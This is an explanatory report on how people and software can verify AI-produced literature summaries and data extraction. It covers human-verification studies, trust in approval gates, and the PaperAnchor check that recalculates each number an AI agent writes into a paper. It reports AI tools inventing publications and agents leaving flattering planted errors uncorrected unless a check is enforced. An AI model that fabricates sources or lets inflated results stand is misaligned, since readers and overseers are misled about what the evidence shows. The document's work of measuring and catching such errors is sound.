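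Several of the drug-development experts interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) checked AI output against the original papers after coming across invented publications and inaccurate summaries. They found this hard when the tool didn't link its claims to particular passages. One stopped using AI to find literature.

### A person verifying each extracted item

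Checking can be part of data extraction for systematic reviews. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* compared human-only extraction with a method in which Claude extracted the data from each study and a person verified every item. The data comprised 9,341 elements from 63 studies in six reviews.

| | Claude plus human verification | People alone |
|---|---|---|
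| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of reported data correctly extracted | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. With an average of 148 items per study, the percentages equal about 13 incorrect items with the assisted method and 16 without it, including about four major errors in each case. The main benefit was therefore the time saved, with no sign of lower accuracy.

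Missed items were the most common error in both methods, and they are hard to catch by checking entries one by one. If the model has entered "139 analysed", the person can look up that number, but to confirm that a field should be empty, they have to search the whole paper. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* found a similar pattern with OpenAI's o3-mini. Of the model's 164 errors, 83 were omissions and only 14 were inventions. Somebody who checked only the completed entries would have missed about half of the errors.

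The person checking the summary also needs the right version of the paper. The preprint of the six-review study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, gives the precision of the assisted method as 98.9%. The journal version gives 99.2% for the assisted method and 98.9% for people alone. A summary that gave 98.9% for the assisted method would be correct for the preprint but wrong for the journal version.

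The study used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models would probably leave fewer errors for a person to catch. But people may check less carefully when they rarely find anything wrong, so the error rate after checking might not fall as much as the model's. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a plan for a similar comparison on 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has no results yet, and that model is no longer recent either.

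#### Required approval without careful checking

A system that requires a person's approval can't easily ensure that the person reads the work first. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, had 63 people use a literature-review tool that stops at three points until the user approves its work. After about 15 minutes, 22 of them rated their trust in its summaries without additional human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust it more, though the correlation was weak (0.30). The survey measured reported trust, so it doesn't show how many people approved work they hadn't read.

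Checking more closely where errors have already appeared can reduce the burden. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes how a team used AI summaries of 280 papers and checked them in stages. If a paper was relevant, they skimmed it to find errors and omissions in its summary. They read it in full if it was a key source or the AI had made several errors.

This makes sense because several errors in one summary are evidence of more. But the team set aside some papers after reading at most the abstract and the AI summary. If an error made a relevant paper look irrelevant, the later stages could not correct it.

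### Software that recalculates each number

An automatic check can run while the text is still being written, before anyone has relied on it. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, present a program that does this for AI agents writing papers from their own research data. It works in five steps:

1. The agent types a number in the paper and attaches a tag that readers don't see.
2. The agent also writes a "recipe", a few lines of code that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data, with a one-line description of what it calculates.
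3. The program runs the recipe after the edit. It rejects recipes that contain the printed number or that take their data from written notes, and it makes sure that the data files haven't changed since the session began.
4. The program compares the result with the printed number.
5. If they disagree, the program sends the agent a message with the location of the number and the value from the recipe.

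The comparison allows for rounding, as the GRIM test does. If the agent prints an accuracy of 84.8% and the recipe returns 81.8421, the number fails the check, and the agent receives a message with the correct value.

The agent states in the recipe where each number came from, so the program doesn't have to guess. Searching for a match works much less well in a large collection of data. In a sample of numbers that agents had added to papers, people found 16 errors by recalculating the values. Checking the recipes caught 14 of them, while an earlier program that looked for matching stored values caught three.

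#### Automatic and optional checks

To find out when the check should run, Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers, up to six in each. Most made the paper's own method look better, and the rest changed the last digit of a number. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised every draft in response to a review by an AI model, under seven arrangements.

| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Writer's steps per paper |
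|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Check available as an optional tool | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusal of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit of the finished paper by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 for the auditor |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits that fail | 0 | 19.9 |
| Program fills in the number from the recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

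The optional tool used the same code and rules as the automatic check, yet it left about as many errors as no check. To remove the errors, the writer needed to know which number was wrong and what value the data gave. The random refusals show that interrupting the writer wasn't enough.

The audit of the finished paper came close to matching the automatic check, but it needed a second, larger model. The audit also led the writer to change 14 numbers that their recipes had confirmed, 13 of them because of a disagreement in one paper about which models to count.

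Results with the optional tool varied by model. Claude Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 errors per paper and Claude Opus 5.5 left none, although both took at least five times as many steps as Sonnet. Nguyen and Bagci didn't test Haiku or Opus without the tool, so it may not be the reason they did better than Sonnet. With automatic messages, none of the three models left any planted errors. Sonnet also corrected every flattering error when the "lead author" told it in a note not to weaken the paper's main results.

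Requiring the agent, Sonnet, to write a recipe reduced the new numbers it added from about 31 per paper to between 10 and 13. A reader might prefer fewer numbers with clear origins, but some useful analyses could be missing.

#### AI reviewers and wrong numbers

Reviewing the finished text is a poor substitute for checking it against the source. Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper, then had three Claude models review them. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100, depending on the model. By comparison, two reviews of the same unaltered paper differed by 2.0 to 4.8 points.

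The nine-in-ten figure probably overstates how often the reviewers detected an error, because it includes numbers quoted in a review's own summary of the paper, where a model could repeat a wrong value without detecting the error.

The models did better when they could compare two versions of a paper. In a pilot test, they saw the original and altered versions together and preferred the original in 88% to 94% of pairs. This is a reason to give a human or model checker the summary and its source side by side, instead of asking whether the summary seems reliable.

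#### A wrong number that passes

The planted errors were the kind the program can catch, because each was in a number that already had a working recipe. The program cannot detect a recipe that calculates the wrong thing. For example, one agent wrote that there were 14 series in a dataset, and the number passed because its recipe correctly counted 14 entries. But the sentence meant distinct series, and there were only 12 of those, because two entries were variants of others.

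Both of the natural errors that the recipes missed were of this kind. The program stores the agent's description of each calculation, but it doesn't compare the description with the sentence in the paper. An audit by Claude Opus 5.5 caught 12 of the 16 natural errors, including the two that the recipes missed, so the two methods together caught all 16.

The recipes also produced false alarms, failing 24 of 193 numbers that two AI auditors had independently judged correct. Some of these failures came from missing tags or from recipes that the agent had given up on, both of which it could fix during a normal session.

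### Checking a summary of a published paper

A person checking a summary usually has the published paper but not the raw data, so they can't rerun the calculations. They often don't need to, because most numbers in a summary are copied from the paper. A paper also contains far fewer numbers than an agent's files, so they can find the right one more easily, but they still have to decide what it refers to.

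The zero error rate may not hold for people, because Nguyen and Bagci tested no human writers. The agents corrected a number whenever the program gave them the right value, but a busy reader might ignore the tenth warning on a page. PaperAnchor checks only numbers, so it would not detect a missing side effect or a conclusion that is too broad.

Automatic checks probably also help with summaries, since most people in the citation experiments didn't check when it was left to them. A summarising tool could show the source passage beside each number by default. Without such a tool, a reader can ask for the summary and the source passages in the same prompt.

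The reader can also ask the model for a short description of what each number counts, like the one in a PaperAnchor recipe, and compare it with the sentence in the summary. For "a study of 412 nurses" in the nurses' trial, a correct description would be "412 nurses screened for eligibility", which shows that the summary gave the number screened as the number studied. The model may also get the description wrong, so the reader should confirm it in the source passage.
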